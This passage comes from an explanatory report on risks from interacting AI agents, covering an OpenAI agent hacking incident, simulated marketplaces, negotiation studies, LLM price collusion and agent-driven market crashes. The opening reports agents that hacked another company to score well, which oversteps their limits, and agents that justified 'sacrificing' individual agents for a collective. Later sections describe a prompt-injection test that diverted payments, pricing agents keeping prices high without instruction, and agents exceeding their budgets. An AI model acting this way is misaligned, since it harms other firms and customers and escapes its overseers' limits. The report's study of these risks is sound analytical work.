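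Commentators disagree about whether the agents went "rogue", as *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) put it. Stokel-Walker (2026) interviewed experts on both sides for *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, rejected the word because the system had received a task and cheated to complete it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, accepted it in the narrower sense that the behaviour went far beyond what OpenAI intended and that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task. This need not mean that the model had developed malicious goals.

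Both men spoke in July, when the public account described a single agent. They disagree more about the word "rogue" than about the facts, since neither suggests a rebellion. Hobbhahn's narrower meaning fits the case, because "it did what it was told" leaves out the limits that the agents ignored. But many readers will take "rogue" to mean that the agents turned against their makers, so "unauthorised" is a safer description.

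Whether the group had an aim of its own is a separate question. Every agent already had the task of scoring well, so a joint effort to raise scores requires only that agents find it easier to succeed together. This would not so easily explain agents giving up their own scores to help others. Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) reports something close to that, with agents justifying the "sacrifice" of individual agents to further the aims of the "collective".

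Those words are suggestive, but models learn from a great deal of human writing about sacrifice for a common cause and can reproduce its language in similar situations. Anagnou and Salge warn that agents may apologise for breaking a norm and promise to change without doing so, so researchers should measure what agents do. Here they could check whether agents repeatedly accepted worse results on their own tasks to improve the group's, and whether they stopped when the group no longer benefited.

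## What happens when agents buy, sell and set prices?

Each agent in a market may serve only its own principal, but together they determine who trades with whom and at what price. Cheap agents could make it worthwhile to arrange many trades that people now skip as too much trouble. In tests, however, agents have often taken the first acceptable offer, weaker agents have often got worse terms, and sellers' agents have kept prices high without being asked to. Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulations.

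### Trades that are too much trouble today

Transaction costs are the time and money people spend on making a trade, apart from the price of what they buy. They include the costs of finding out prices, negotiating, writing a contract and checking that the other side keeps to it. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that agents can do much of this work very cheaply, and so bring about trades that nobody would otherwise attempt.

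Suppose someone would lend out a drill for as little as $4 a day, and a neighbour would pay up to $12 to borrow it for a day. The loan would create $8 of value. But if finding each other and agreeing terms takes each of them 20 minutes, and they value their time at $15 an hour, arranging the loan costs $10, more than the value it creates. If their AI agents can arrange it for 50 cents each, $7 of the value remains.

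Agents could also change how people bargain. Most people stop haggling because they have better things to do, but an agent can negotiate with many sellers at once and keep going for months. Shahidi and colleagues also expect agents to choose better than people among confusing offers, such as phone contracts, where firms profit when customers misjudge how much they will use.

They offer these as predictions and leave the overall effect on welfare open. Many economists expected the internet to even out prices by making them easy to compare, but it largely didn't. Sellers may respond to agents by making their prices harder to compare. A shopping site may also supply its own agent and steer customers towards the products that earn the site most.

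### When every buyer can ask every seller

Agents that make quotes easy to request also create more work for the firms that provide them. Suppose 1,000 households need a repair on the same day and 50 firms offer one. If each household asks three firms for a quote, the average firm receives 60 requests and wins 20 jobs, or one job for every three quotes. If every household's agent asks all 50 firms, each firm receives 1,000 requests and still wins only 20 jobs on average. At five minutes per quote, the time a firm spends on quotes for each job it wins rises from 15 minutes to more than four hours.

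Households using agents send firms too many requests, because an extra request may save the household a few dollars while the firm bears the cost of answering it. Economists call this congestion. In an example from Shahidi and colleagues, an employer can receive so many AI-written application letters that the best candidate becomes harder to find.

If agents flood firms with requests for quotes, firms could charge for each request, as Cloudflare already lets websites charge programs that read their pages. At 50 cents per quote, asking 50 firms would cost $25, so an agent would have reason to ask only the most promising few. Firms could also have agents write the quotes, which would make answering almost free. Requests would then pile up at any step that still needs a person, such as a visit to inspect a machine.

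### A simulated market with 400 participants

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents can find good trades when both buyers and sellers use them. The team, mostly from Microsoft, built a simulated market. Its larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or contractors. A customer might want crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent can search the market, question the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay.

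An order that meets every requirement is worth to the customer twice the average price of the items, and any other order is worth nothing. If the items cost $20 on average, the right order at $18 leaves the customer $22 better off. If the customer required live music, the same dishes at the same price from a restaurant without it leave the customer $18 worse off. The researchers added up these gains and losses to measure consumer welfare, and ran each experiment five times.

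When agents had to write their own searches, all the proprietary models, including GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did better than a simple rule of buying from the cheapest business that had the right items. When the software instead gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible welfare. So these agents could question businesses and choose between a few good candidates, but had more trouble finding those candidates. One small open model, Qwen3-14B, did badly at every stage and sometimes stopped before paying.

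Giving the agents more choice made their purchases worse. When the search returned 100 results instead of three, welfare fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this didn't improve its results. Easy search therefore helps a customer only if the agent can use what it finds.

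This may be partly because agents rarely waited for a second offer. They accepted the first one 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times, but in the mildest case, GPT-4.1 choosing a contractor, it was 4.5 times (60% for the first offer against 13.3% for the third). Taking the first offer does no harm when several are equally good, but an agent that contacts many unsuitable businesses is more likely to receive a poor offer first. Sellers who expect agents to take the first offer will also spend money on answering faster instead of on better food.

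The researchers also let some businesses use deceptive descriptions, with fake awards, invented reviews, false warnings about rivals' hygiene and two kinds of prompt injection. The stronger injection was disguised as an emergency notice that competitors were under investigation. These tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and GPT-4.1 mostly resisted them. Gemini 2.5 Flash also mostly resisted them but was somewhat vulnerable to the stronger injection. With GPT-4o and two small open models, prompt injection often diverted every payment to the dishonest business. The small models were also misled by fake awards and reviews.

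These models were all at least a year old by late 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current agents shop. The market was also static, so customers could not learn to avoid a restaurant that had cheated them, which is how people usually discipline bad sellers.

### Real goods, and a secret handicap

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real people and possessions. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each employee's agent then received a $100 budget and traded with the others in a chat channel for a week, without consulting its owner. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to hand over the goods. Most said they would do it again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. (One of them had bought a snowboard identical to the one they already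 owned.)

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, but only one run led to real exchanges. In that run and one other, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead, and nobody knew who had which model.

After allowing for differences between items, sellers using Opus earned $2.68 more per item than sellers using Haiku, and buyers using Opus paid $2.45 less than buyers using Haiku. These gaps are about 13% and 12% of the mean price of $20.05. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. In the most striking case, the same buyer paid the same seller $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was.

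Owners hardly noticed the difference between the agents. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, even though the survey let them compare the results of all the runs. But 28 people are too few to rule out a real preference. If 61% of people prefer the stronger agent's results, as 17 of these 28 did, a study would need around 160 people to have a good chance of detecting it. People may also have cared more about which items they got than about a few dollars. Outside an experiment, though, a seller sees only one price, so the difference would be even harder to notice.

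### How far does a stronger agent get better terms?

A larger controlled study partly contradicts Project Deal. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba conduct 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts. Only the buyer knew how strong demand for the product was. The two sides exchanged offers for a quantity and a total payment, and the gains from a deal shrank with each round of delay.

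More capable models were much better at avoiding contracts that lost money for one side. The weakest group accepted such a contract in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. The stronger models also captured more of the possible joint gain, 98.9% against 91.0%, before subtracting losses from delay.

How the gain from a trade was split depended more on which company made the model than on how capable the model was. When copies of a model negotiated with each other, the buyer received an average of 40% of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. The strongest Qwen model, though highly capable, kept only 27% when it sold to other companies' models. Within one family, however, the stronger model tended to get better terms, as in Project Deal, where both models were Claude. A customer who pays for a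 better model from the same company may therefore get better terms, but can't assume that a highly ranked model from another company will bargain well.

Other studies also differ on whether more capable models bargain better. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine older models haggle over real products such as cars and electronics, and the more capable ones generally got better prices. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), a bargaining benchmark, found no consistent link between a model's size and its results.

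Opening offers may explain some of the differences. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told agents what the other side valued. The agents understood this early but didn't reliably get better deals from it, and the opening offers largely determined where the negotiations ended. In one Project Deal example that fits this pattern, Opus first asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several agents bid, while Haiku asked $40 for the same stone and accepted $35.

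The evidence on instructions is also mixed. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic adjusted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. In Liang and Xu's study, the losses from delay stated in the prompts accounted for 90% of the explained variation in who gained. Telling an agent how much it would lose by waiting may therefore matter more than telling it to be aggressive. But both agents in that study knew these numbers, and a real opponent might not believe an agent that claims to be patient.

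Telling an agent that it has a large budget can also make it bargain less effectively. Zhu and colleagues told buyers' agents to get the lowest possible price and gave them different budgets for the same products. Agents with larger budgets settled sooner and won smaller discounts. Some agents also exceeded their budgets or paid more than the retail price. Software outside the model can prevent such mistakes by refusing any payment above a limit. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check for the weaker models.

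### How prices stay high without an agreement

Pricing agents can harm customers even when they serve their owners well. Suppose two repair firms each earn $100 a day at a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns $130 that day. The other firm then cuts its price too, and each earns $60 a day from then on. Undercutting gains the first firm $30 once but loses it $40 on every later day, so an agent can serve its owner by keeping the price high, at customers' expense.

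Let δ be the value a firm places today on a dollar of tomorrow's profit. Keeping the price high for ever is worth 100/(1 − δ), and undercutting is worth 130 + 60δ/(1 − δ). Keeping it high is at least as good when:

100 ≥ 130(1 − δ) + 60δ, or δ ≥ 3/7

Any firm that values a dollar tomorrow at more than about 43 cents today should therefore keep its price unchanged, provided it expects its rival to retaliate against a cut. The firms don't need to communicate, but each must be able to see the other's price. Software strengthens the effect because it can respond to a price cut quickly. If the rival's program matches a cut within an hour, the firm that made the cut has the lower price for an hour instead of a day.

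Economists use the term tacit collusion when sellers keep prices high without an explicit agreement. The theory shows that high prices can last, but not that pricing programs will arrive at them. Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that programs using Q-learning can. Each program keeps a table of how much profit each price should eventually bring, given the prices both sellers charged in the previous round. It usually picks the price with the highest entry and occasionally tries another at random. It then moves the entry for that price towards the profit it just earned plus the discounted value of the best price in the next round. After enough rounds, the entries for price cuts reflect the low profits that follow them. The programs in the study learned to punish a cut with lower prices for several rounds and then gradually return to the high price.

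Many economists doubted that firms would use pricing programs that learn by trial and error, because the training is long and costly and competitors can exploit the programs while they learn. Language models don't need this training. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested two GPT-4 agents that set prices for rival products over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices, its own sales and profits, and its own notes. The instructions told the agents to maximize long-run profit and didn't mention cooperation or say that the rival was a computer.

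At the competitive price of 1.47, neither seller could gain in a single round by changing only its own price. A monopolist who owned both products would have charged 1.92. In both sets of 21 runs, the agents kept prices above the competitive level, but how far above depended on a few words in the prompt. When the prompt mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, the average price was 1.69. When it only repeated the emphasis on profit, prices were higher, sometimes even above the monopoly price.

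Fish and colleagues then looked for the cause. The agents tended to respond to a rival's price cut with cuts of their own that faded over several rounds, much as the Q-learning programs did. The researchers also rewound the runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, which made the agent set higher prices. This shows that such a sentence can raise prices, but not that it usually did, because only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war.

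When Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-focused version with a newer model, GPT-5.2, in February 2026, the effect persisted. The average price was 1.79, or 22% above the competitive level.

### What the agent can see

The information an agent receives may affect prices more than the model it uses. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) examines markets where sellers offer identical goods and the cheapest gets every customer. Most ordinary learning programs eventually push prices in such markets down almost to cost. Language-model agents kept prices high when they chose a new price every round and saw the full record of both sellers' prices. Agents that received only summaries of their own results and revised their pricing every 25 or 50 rounds drove prices down almost to cost.

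The researchers changed the features one at a time in a market with differentiated products. Hiding the rival's prices and replacing the full record with a summary made the most difference. They ran each version only five times and the results varied widely, so the size of each effect is uncertain. Even so, an inspector who read only the prompt and the name of the model could easily miss the cause of high prices.

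Bichler and colleagues also found a reason for firms to adopt such agents. Over 2,000 rounds against four ordinary learning programs, the agents with summaries took 71% to 72% of the two sellers' joint profit by adapting faster and undercutting. Customers therefore benefit initially when one firm switches. But one program that used the rival's prices stayed just below a language-model agent's high price and took 71% of the joint profit.

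### More sellers and different software

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what stops colluding AI agents from keeping prices high. Most of the agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open model. Patient agents valued each round's profit at 95% of the previous round's, while short-sighted agents cared only about the current round. Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds. The price percentages compare the average price with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers.

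| Sellers | Average price | Above $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient, only one sees the rival's past prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| Two patient, one with a smaller model | $1.78 | 21% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | $1.58 | 8% |
| Three patient agents | $2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient agents | $1.63 | 11% |
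| Five patient agents | $1.51 | 3% |

In theory, high prices are harder to sustain with more sellers. If n firms sell identical goods, each gets 1/n of the profit at the high price, but a firm that undercuts the others briefly gets all of it. The high price lasts only if δ is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two firms and 0.8 for five. The results in the table broadly fit this pattern, apart from the jump at three sellers.

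But the percentages probably make larger markets look more competitive than they were. In the demand model that Fish and colleagues used, the competitive price is the same $1.47 with two sellers, but it falls to about $1.37 with three and $1.31 with five. If Keppo and colleagues left the other settings unchanged, five agents still charged about 15% more than the competitive price, not 3%. The monopoly price for three sellers would be $2.00, which is the price the three agents reached. Adding a fourth and fifth seller clearly helped customers, but five may not be enough to restore competition.

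Using different models may not lower prices much. Pairing a large model with a small one barely changed the price, because the small one learned to follow the large one. Both were versions of DeepSeek-R1, so this doesn't show how a Claude agent and a Gemini agent would price against each other. However, Fish and colleagues report that in later work they found that models from Anthropic and Google also tend to price high, to varying degrees.

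Mixing language models with other kinds of software had a larger effect, and Keppo and colleagues suggest that regulators encourage it. One of Bichler and colleagues' examples shows how this could fail. They paired a language-model agent with a simple program that raised its price one step after a sale and lowered it one step after a round without one. The agent began to match the program's price, and each tie split the customers between them. The program counted this as a sale and raised its price, and the agent followed. Both reached the highest allowed price by round 21. This was a single run, but a shop could easily set up a simple rule like this.

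High prices also held up better with a more capable model. When Keppo and colleagues repeated some tests with GPT-5-mini, two patient agents priced 57% above the competitive level. Prices were still 36% above that level when one agent was made short-sighted, and 42% above it when one agent could not see its rival's prices. An instruction to avoid collusion lowered the price of two patient agents much further, to 29% below the competitive level, close to cost. Few firms would choose to give that instruction, and outsiders would struggle to check whether a firm had given it.

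### What real transactions have shown

Project Deal shows that agents can complete small trades between colleagues and leave most of them satisfied. Its evidence that stronger agents get better prices relies on the runs that led to no exchange of goods. Commercial negotiating agents, such as those that deal with Walmart's suppliers, often still negotiate with people.

The best field evidence on pricing comes from German petrol stations and predates language-model agents. A study by Assad and colleagues, cited by Keppo and colleagues, found that pricing software raised stations' profit margins only where all the local competitors had adopted it. This fits the theory well, since a single station that keeps cutting its price can stop the others from keeping theirs high. Fish and colleagues also cite a study in which markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing, but those firms may have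 differed from the rest in other ways.

In the best-known legal case, the US Department of Justice reached a settlement with RealPage, whose software landlords used to set rents. The settlement targeted the use of competitors' private data, a simpler problem than programs that learn to cooperate. Restricting such data could also make tacit collusion harder, because the simulated agents depended heavily on seeing each other's prices.

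The airlines Delta and Virgin Atlantic and the Chinese second-hand marketplace Xianyu are among the businesses that have begun to set real prices with generative AI. In January 2026, Keppo and colleagues considered these deployments too recent to have produced public data on a useful scale. It is therefore unknown whether language-model agents have raised any consumer price through tacit collusion. The first places to look are markets like the German petrol stations, where a few sellers compete for the same customers and can easily see each other's prices.

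## Could AI agents destabilise financial markets?

AI agents would probably make a fast market crash worse if they managed a large share of investors' money and followed similar rules about when to sell. They don't seem to trade enough to do that yet, and nobody appears to have publicly traced a market disruption to them. The evidence for the danger comes from simulations and from past crashes that simpler trading programs made worse.

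### How a selling spiral works

A fall in a share's price can start a selling spiral. Some investors sell when the price falls. A fund may have promised to limit its clients' losses, or an investor who bought with borrowed money may have to repay the lender. Their sales lower the price further, which makes more investors sell.

Suppose bad news lowers share prices by 1%, and every fall sets off enough automatic selling to cause another fall half as large. The total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2%. More generally, if each fall causes another that is g times as large, an initial fall of d grows to:

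Total fall = d / (1 − g)

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) calls g the loop gain. At a gain of 0.8, the 1% fall becomes 5%, and at 0.95 it becomes 20%. At 1 or above, the sum has no limit, so prices keep falling until enough new buyers appear or the exchange stops trading. The gain depends on how much of the market follows a selling rule, how much each follower sells after a given fall, and how far each sale moves the price. In a panic, each sale moves the price further because buyers become scarce.

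Programs have worsened such spirals before. In October 1987, when US shares fell by more than a fifth in one day, investors had $60–90 billion in portfolio insurance, a strategy that used formulas to sell shares as prices fell. Each investor wanted to limit their own losses, but they could not all sell at once without pushing prices down further.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-known crash of the computer-trading era, the flash crash of 6 May 2010, took minutes. According to a joint report that September by the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, prices were already falling that day because of worries about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The company had set its program to sell in proportion to recent trading volume, whatever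 the price.

High-frequency trading firms, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then began rapidly reselling them to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. These trades raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster, although few new buyers had arrived.

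At 2:45 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago futures exchange paused trading for five seconds, and the futures price began to recover. But many automated traders in individual shares had withdrawn, leaving so few buyers that some shares briefly sold for a penny. The Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points at its lowest, or about 9%, but most shares were back near their earlier prices by 3 p.m. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) puts the value that briefly disappeared at nearly $1 trillion. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

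US authorities later said that a British trader's fake orders had also contributed to the crash. It still shows that programs can do serious damage together even when each follows its instructions, and that a very short pause can help stop prices from spiralling.

The United States had introduced market-wide circuit breakers after the 1987 crash, but the 2010 fall was too small to trigger them. Regulators then tightened the rules. Since 2013, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close has halted all US share trading for 15 minutes, unless it comes near the end of the day. A 13% fall causes a second halt, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. Another rule, Limit Up-Limit Down, pauses trading in a single share for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted range. Market-wide halts occurred four times in March 2020. They give people time to check the news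 and decide whether to buy, but only after prices have fallen a long way.

### The Bank of England's warning

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, applied these concerns to AI agents in *Agents of change* (2026), a speech on 30 June. She said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. If trading agents then respond similarly to the same triggers, they could amplify volatility when markets are already under stress. This could get worse if the agents drift from their original objectives. Supervisors therefore need to ask whether they can observe and contain the agents' joint behaviour, as well as whether each firm uses its models properly.

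Breeden also considered it unrealistic for a person to approve every action an agent takes. The 2010 crash illustrates the difficulty, since a five-second pause triggered by software helped to end the fall in futures. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, described the speech as a potential shift by the Bank, which had insisted for years that existing rules were sufficient.

One option Breeden raised was a market-wide guardrail, similar to a circuit breaker or kill switch, for use if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) reported in September that the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, had also called for a kill switch. A switch that stopped only AI agents would also stop those that were buying, and the withdrawal of automated buyers sent some shares to a penny in 2010. Halting all trading would avoid that problem, but it would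 also stop people from trading when they may most need to.

According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank's Financial Policy Committee returned to the subject in November and warned that agents could also speed up movements of bank deposits, even if every agent worked as intended. If thousands of households told their agents to move their savings at the first sign that a bank was in trouble, the bank could lose in minutes what it would once have lost over several days, and have far less time to raise cash.

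The Bank is also working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, on *Project Logos* (2026), a simulated market in which language-model agents manage portfolios. Breeden said that the simulations should help to show which features of an agent's design cause herding, meaning that many traders buy or sell together. The project does not seem to have published any results yet. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has produced 12 practices for adopting AI responsibly, covering matters such as management oversight, testing and incidents. These practices should help firms to avoid their own mistakes, but many well-managed firms could still sell at the same time.

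### A simulation of AI wealth managers

Kohli's October 2026 model is the most detailed attempt to estimate how much agents could deepen a market fall. It simulates a market in 20 large US shares, starting from their actual daily returns from 1990 to 2022. Each client has an agent that forms views on the shares, checks the portfolio's risk and trades. The agents follow fixed rules and are not language models, but Kohli chose many of the settings to match measurements of real models and investors.

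In the standard version, agents manage 5% of the market. About 80% of them use one provider's model, matching the leading chatbot's share of use in September 2026. Half the agents sell when recent volatility rises above a target, and three in ten halve their holdings if a client's portfolio falls 15% from its peak. All the agents trade immediately, and clients consult them more often after large price moves. Price effects follow a square-root rule, so four times as much selling moves a price only twice as far.

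Kohli measured how far the agents caused the whole index to fall over five days, and reported the loss that was exceeded in only the worst 1% of five-day periods. This tail loss was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5%, and 2.16% when they managed 15%. Quadrupling the agents' share roughly doubles this loss. No share in this range caused a runaway collapse, because the square-root rule weakens each further round of selling. When Kohli instead assumed that price effects rise in direct proportion to sales and that every agent uses the selling rules, the tail loss rose from about 3% to 10.5% as the agents' share grew from 5% to 20%.

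Trading speed also mattered. With identical views, the agents caused about 1.5 to 1.9 times the tail loss of an older kind of automated adviser that reviews each client once a month. Yet the market's ordinary volatility barely rose, from 19.5% a year without agents to 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market, so a regulator watching only volatility would miss the danger.

Kohli also added agents to seven past periods of market stress. In the 2020 crash, these shares fell by about 40%, and agents with 10% of the market deepened the fall by another 8.6 percentage points. In 2008 the agents reduced the maximum fall by about 1.5 percentage points, because they sold early and started buying again before prices reached the bottom. Agents with these rules are therefore most dangerous in a sudden crash.

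### Why different models didn't help

All the agents' views in Kohli's model were together equivalent to those of about two independent investors, according to the correlation formula. Increasing the variety of AI models by replacing the dominant provider with ten equal ones had no clear effect on the tail loss, but changing how the agents traded had a large effect.

| Change to the agents | Effect on tail loss |
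|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | No clear change (0%, ±5) |
| Much more personalised views | +6% (±3) |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% (±6) |
| Limit on agents' total daily trading, after heavy trading | −35% (±4) |
| Different settings for each agent's risk rules | −52% (±6) |
| The three trading changes together | −63% (±4) |

The agents' views are mostly about which shares to prefer. An agent that prefers a retailer to a carmaker sells one and buys the other. If a million agents agree, the carmaker's shares fall and the retailer's rise, but the index barely moves. A volatility rule instead sells some of everything and buys nothing in return. The agents all measure much the same volatility, so they sell together even if they disagree about every company.

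Varying the settings worked best against the volatility rules, because it makes agents reduce their holdings at different times and by different amounts. Spreading out the trades worked best against the rules that sell after a loss, since those rules produce sudden, large sales. The three trading changes together had no measurable cost for clients.

Using models from several providers still limits the damage when one provider's model fails. Kohli gave some agents a falsely pessimistic view of the market for five days. The index fell by 1.05% when this affected only the dominant provider's model, and by 0.19% when it affected only one of ten equal providers. When it affected every provider, the index fell by about 1.2% to 1.3%, regardless of how many providers there were.

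That last result also exposes a weakness in the main finding, because agents' views do lower the whole index if they become gloomy about everything at once. The misleading commentary in Ross and colleagues' study had a similar effect on real language models, though in a market with only one asset. If real agents often change their minds about the whole market together, the similarity of their views will matter more than Kohli's main results suggest.

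The exact percentages are uncertain too. The tail loss was 1.41% in one set of runs and 1.95% in another, although both appear to use the same standard version. Kohli also left out professional traders, who might soften a crash by buying when agents push prices too low, or deepen it by selling before they expect the agents to sell. The finding about trading rules is more robust, since the combined changes reduced the tail loss by 59% to 70% under 14 other sets of assumptions.

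### One headline, 400 sellers

Wang and Saxena tested actual language models, which fills one of the gaps in Kohli's work. They gave three models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google, a position in a share and a fake headline. All three sold the entire position. The models did the same when given the text of a real hoax from 2000, a false press release that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. People believed that hoax too, so the result doesn't show that agents are more gullible than human traders.

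The researchers then simulated a market with hundreds of agents that made decisions the way the models had. With 400 agents, a single fake headline crashed the market in every run, because all the agents sold everything within one decision cycle. Another test simulated a fall as large as the one in 2010, without an attacker. Adding 400 agents based on a model that sells when prices fall deepened the drop from 9.2% to 17.3%. The number 400 is meaningful only relative to the size of the simulated market, so regulators can't use it to determine how many agents a real exchange could tolerate.

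The Limit Up-Limit Down pause, which US exchanges introduced because of the 2010 crash, never started in 300 runs with a fake headline. Two other controls prevented both kinds of damage: an automatic halt that doesn't wait for the language model to respond, and firm loss limits outside the model. Wang and Saxena found no such halt in the 15 academic trading-agent designs they reviewed. Like Kohli's results, theirs suggest that controls on trading can work even if the models still make similar decisions.

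### Programs that profit from other people's herding

In the crashes described so far, the sellers harm one another by accident. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji instead studied programs that profit from instability. Goldstein, of the Wharton business school, summarised two of their papers in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (2026).

The programs act as speculators with early information about an asset's value. They use Q-learning, the trial-and-error method from the earlier pricing studies. In the first paper, they learned to trade less aggressively on their information, which raised their joint profits but made prices less informative and the asset harder to trade. The second paper, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, gave the programs some ability to anticipate how today's trades would affect tomorrow's market. It also added trend-following investors, who buy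 when prices rise and sell when they fall.

The programs learned a strategy that works roughly like this. Suppose good news raises a share's true value from $100 to $110. The speculators buy heavily and push the price to $115. Trend-followers see it rising and buy too, taking it to $120. The speculators then sell to them, and the price drops back to $110. Anyone who bought near the top has lost up to $10 a share, much of it to the speculators.

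It may be misleading to call this deliberate, because the programs did not communicate and nobody told them to manipulate the price. They repeated the strategy because it had been profitable. This is still very different from accidental herding, in which agents lose money because they all sell together. Investors have a reason to change the settings of an agent that loses money this way, but speculators whose programs profit from a bubble have a reason to leave them unchanged. Rules that vary agents' settings might therefore reduce herding without stopping this kind of manipulation. Goldstein points out that regulators traditionally look for evidence of communication or intent, neither of which they would find here.

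*Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) cites an earlier result by De Long and colleagues that rational speculators can amplify the trades of trend-followers. The paper's new finding is that several trading programs can learn to do this together without an agreement.

Speculators could profit at the expense of language-model agents. Kohli cites research in which language models' forecasts relied on recent returns about three times as strongly as people's did. If households' agents trade on such forecasts, speculators would have many more trend-followers to exploit.

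Nobody has shown that this happens in a real market. Goldstein argues that results from AI experiments should carry over better than those from human ones, because the programs have no information about whether they are in a laboratory. But a real market would have more rival speculators, changing conditions and investors who may stop following trends after losing money. A program's early mistakes would also lose real money.

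### Do agents make prices better?

On ordinary days, AI agents may well make markets work better. *Deep Learning to Trade* (2025) cites studies suggesting that machine learning finds information about companies and future returns that makes share prices more accurate. Older trading programs also made shares cheaper to trade. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld found in 2011 that algorithmic trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices on the New York Stock Exchange, particularly for large companies.

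The evidence on language models is more mixed. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that the models generally kept the price close to the asset's true value and produced much smaller bubbles than people tend to. Their strategies also varied less than people's, which helps if those strategies are sound but is dangerous if the models all make the same mistake. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found less favourable results. Its language-model traders expected recent price changes to continue and reproduced familiar patterns from experiments with people.

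The same agents can improve prices at one time and distort them at another, as they did in Ross and colleagues' simulation. High-frequency traders likewise make it easy to buy and sell on most days, but many automated traders withdrew during the 2010 flash crash, when liquidity was most needed. Average prices over a calm year are therefore weak evidence of how agents would behave in a panic.

### How much do they trade now?

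Agents still seem to do only a small part of trading, although there is no direct count. The Financial Policy Committee judged in November 2026 that the use of agents in systemically important financial functions remained limited. Business Quarter also relays figures from the Bank of England and FCA's survey of financial firms, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). About 80% of respondents to the full survey used agents to support human-controlled decisions, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These are shares of firms, not of trades, and many of the agents may have nothing to do with trading.

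Individual investors have more direct access. Wang and Saxena cite more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts at the American broker Robinhood by September 2026. If each held an illustrative $10,000, together they would hold $1.5 billion. That is far less than the lowest share in Kohli's simulations, 1% of the market, which would be hundreds of billions of dollars if applied to all US shares. Far more people take advice from AI and then trade themselves. In a March 2026 survey of 938 US investors that Kohli cites, 62% used AI tools for investment decisions. Their trades could be similar too, but people would not all place them within seconds.

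The recorded failures are small. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) describes a trading bot that sent someone $250,000 instead of a small tip, a mistake that hurt the bot's owner but not the market. The OECD incident monitor's entry *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026) lists what the Bank warned about as a plausible future harm.

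The lack of a known disruption is only modestly reassuring, because researchers can't see which traders use which algorithms. Kohli suggests that investment platforms report the combined trades of all their agents without revealing individual clients' trades. In the simulations, an index combining those totals with market volatility and the price effect of trades explained 56% of the variation in later tail losses. The agents' share of the market explained 23%, and the concentration of model providers explained none.

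## What happens to institutions that must read whatever they are sent?

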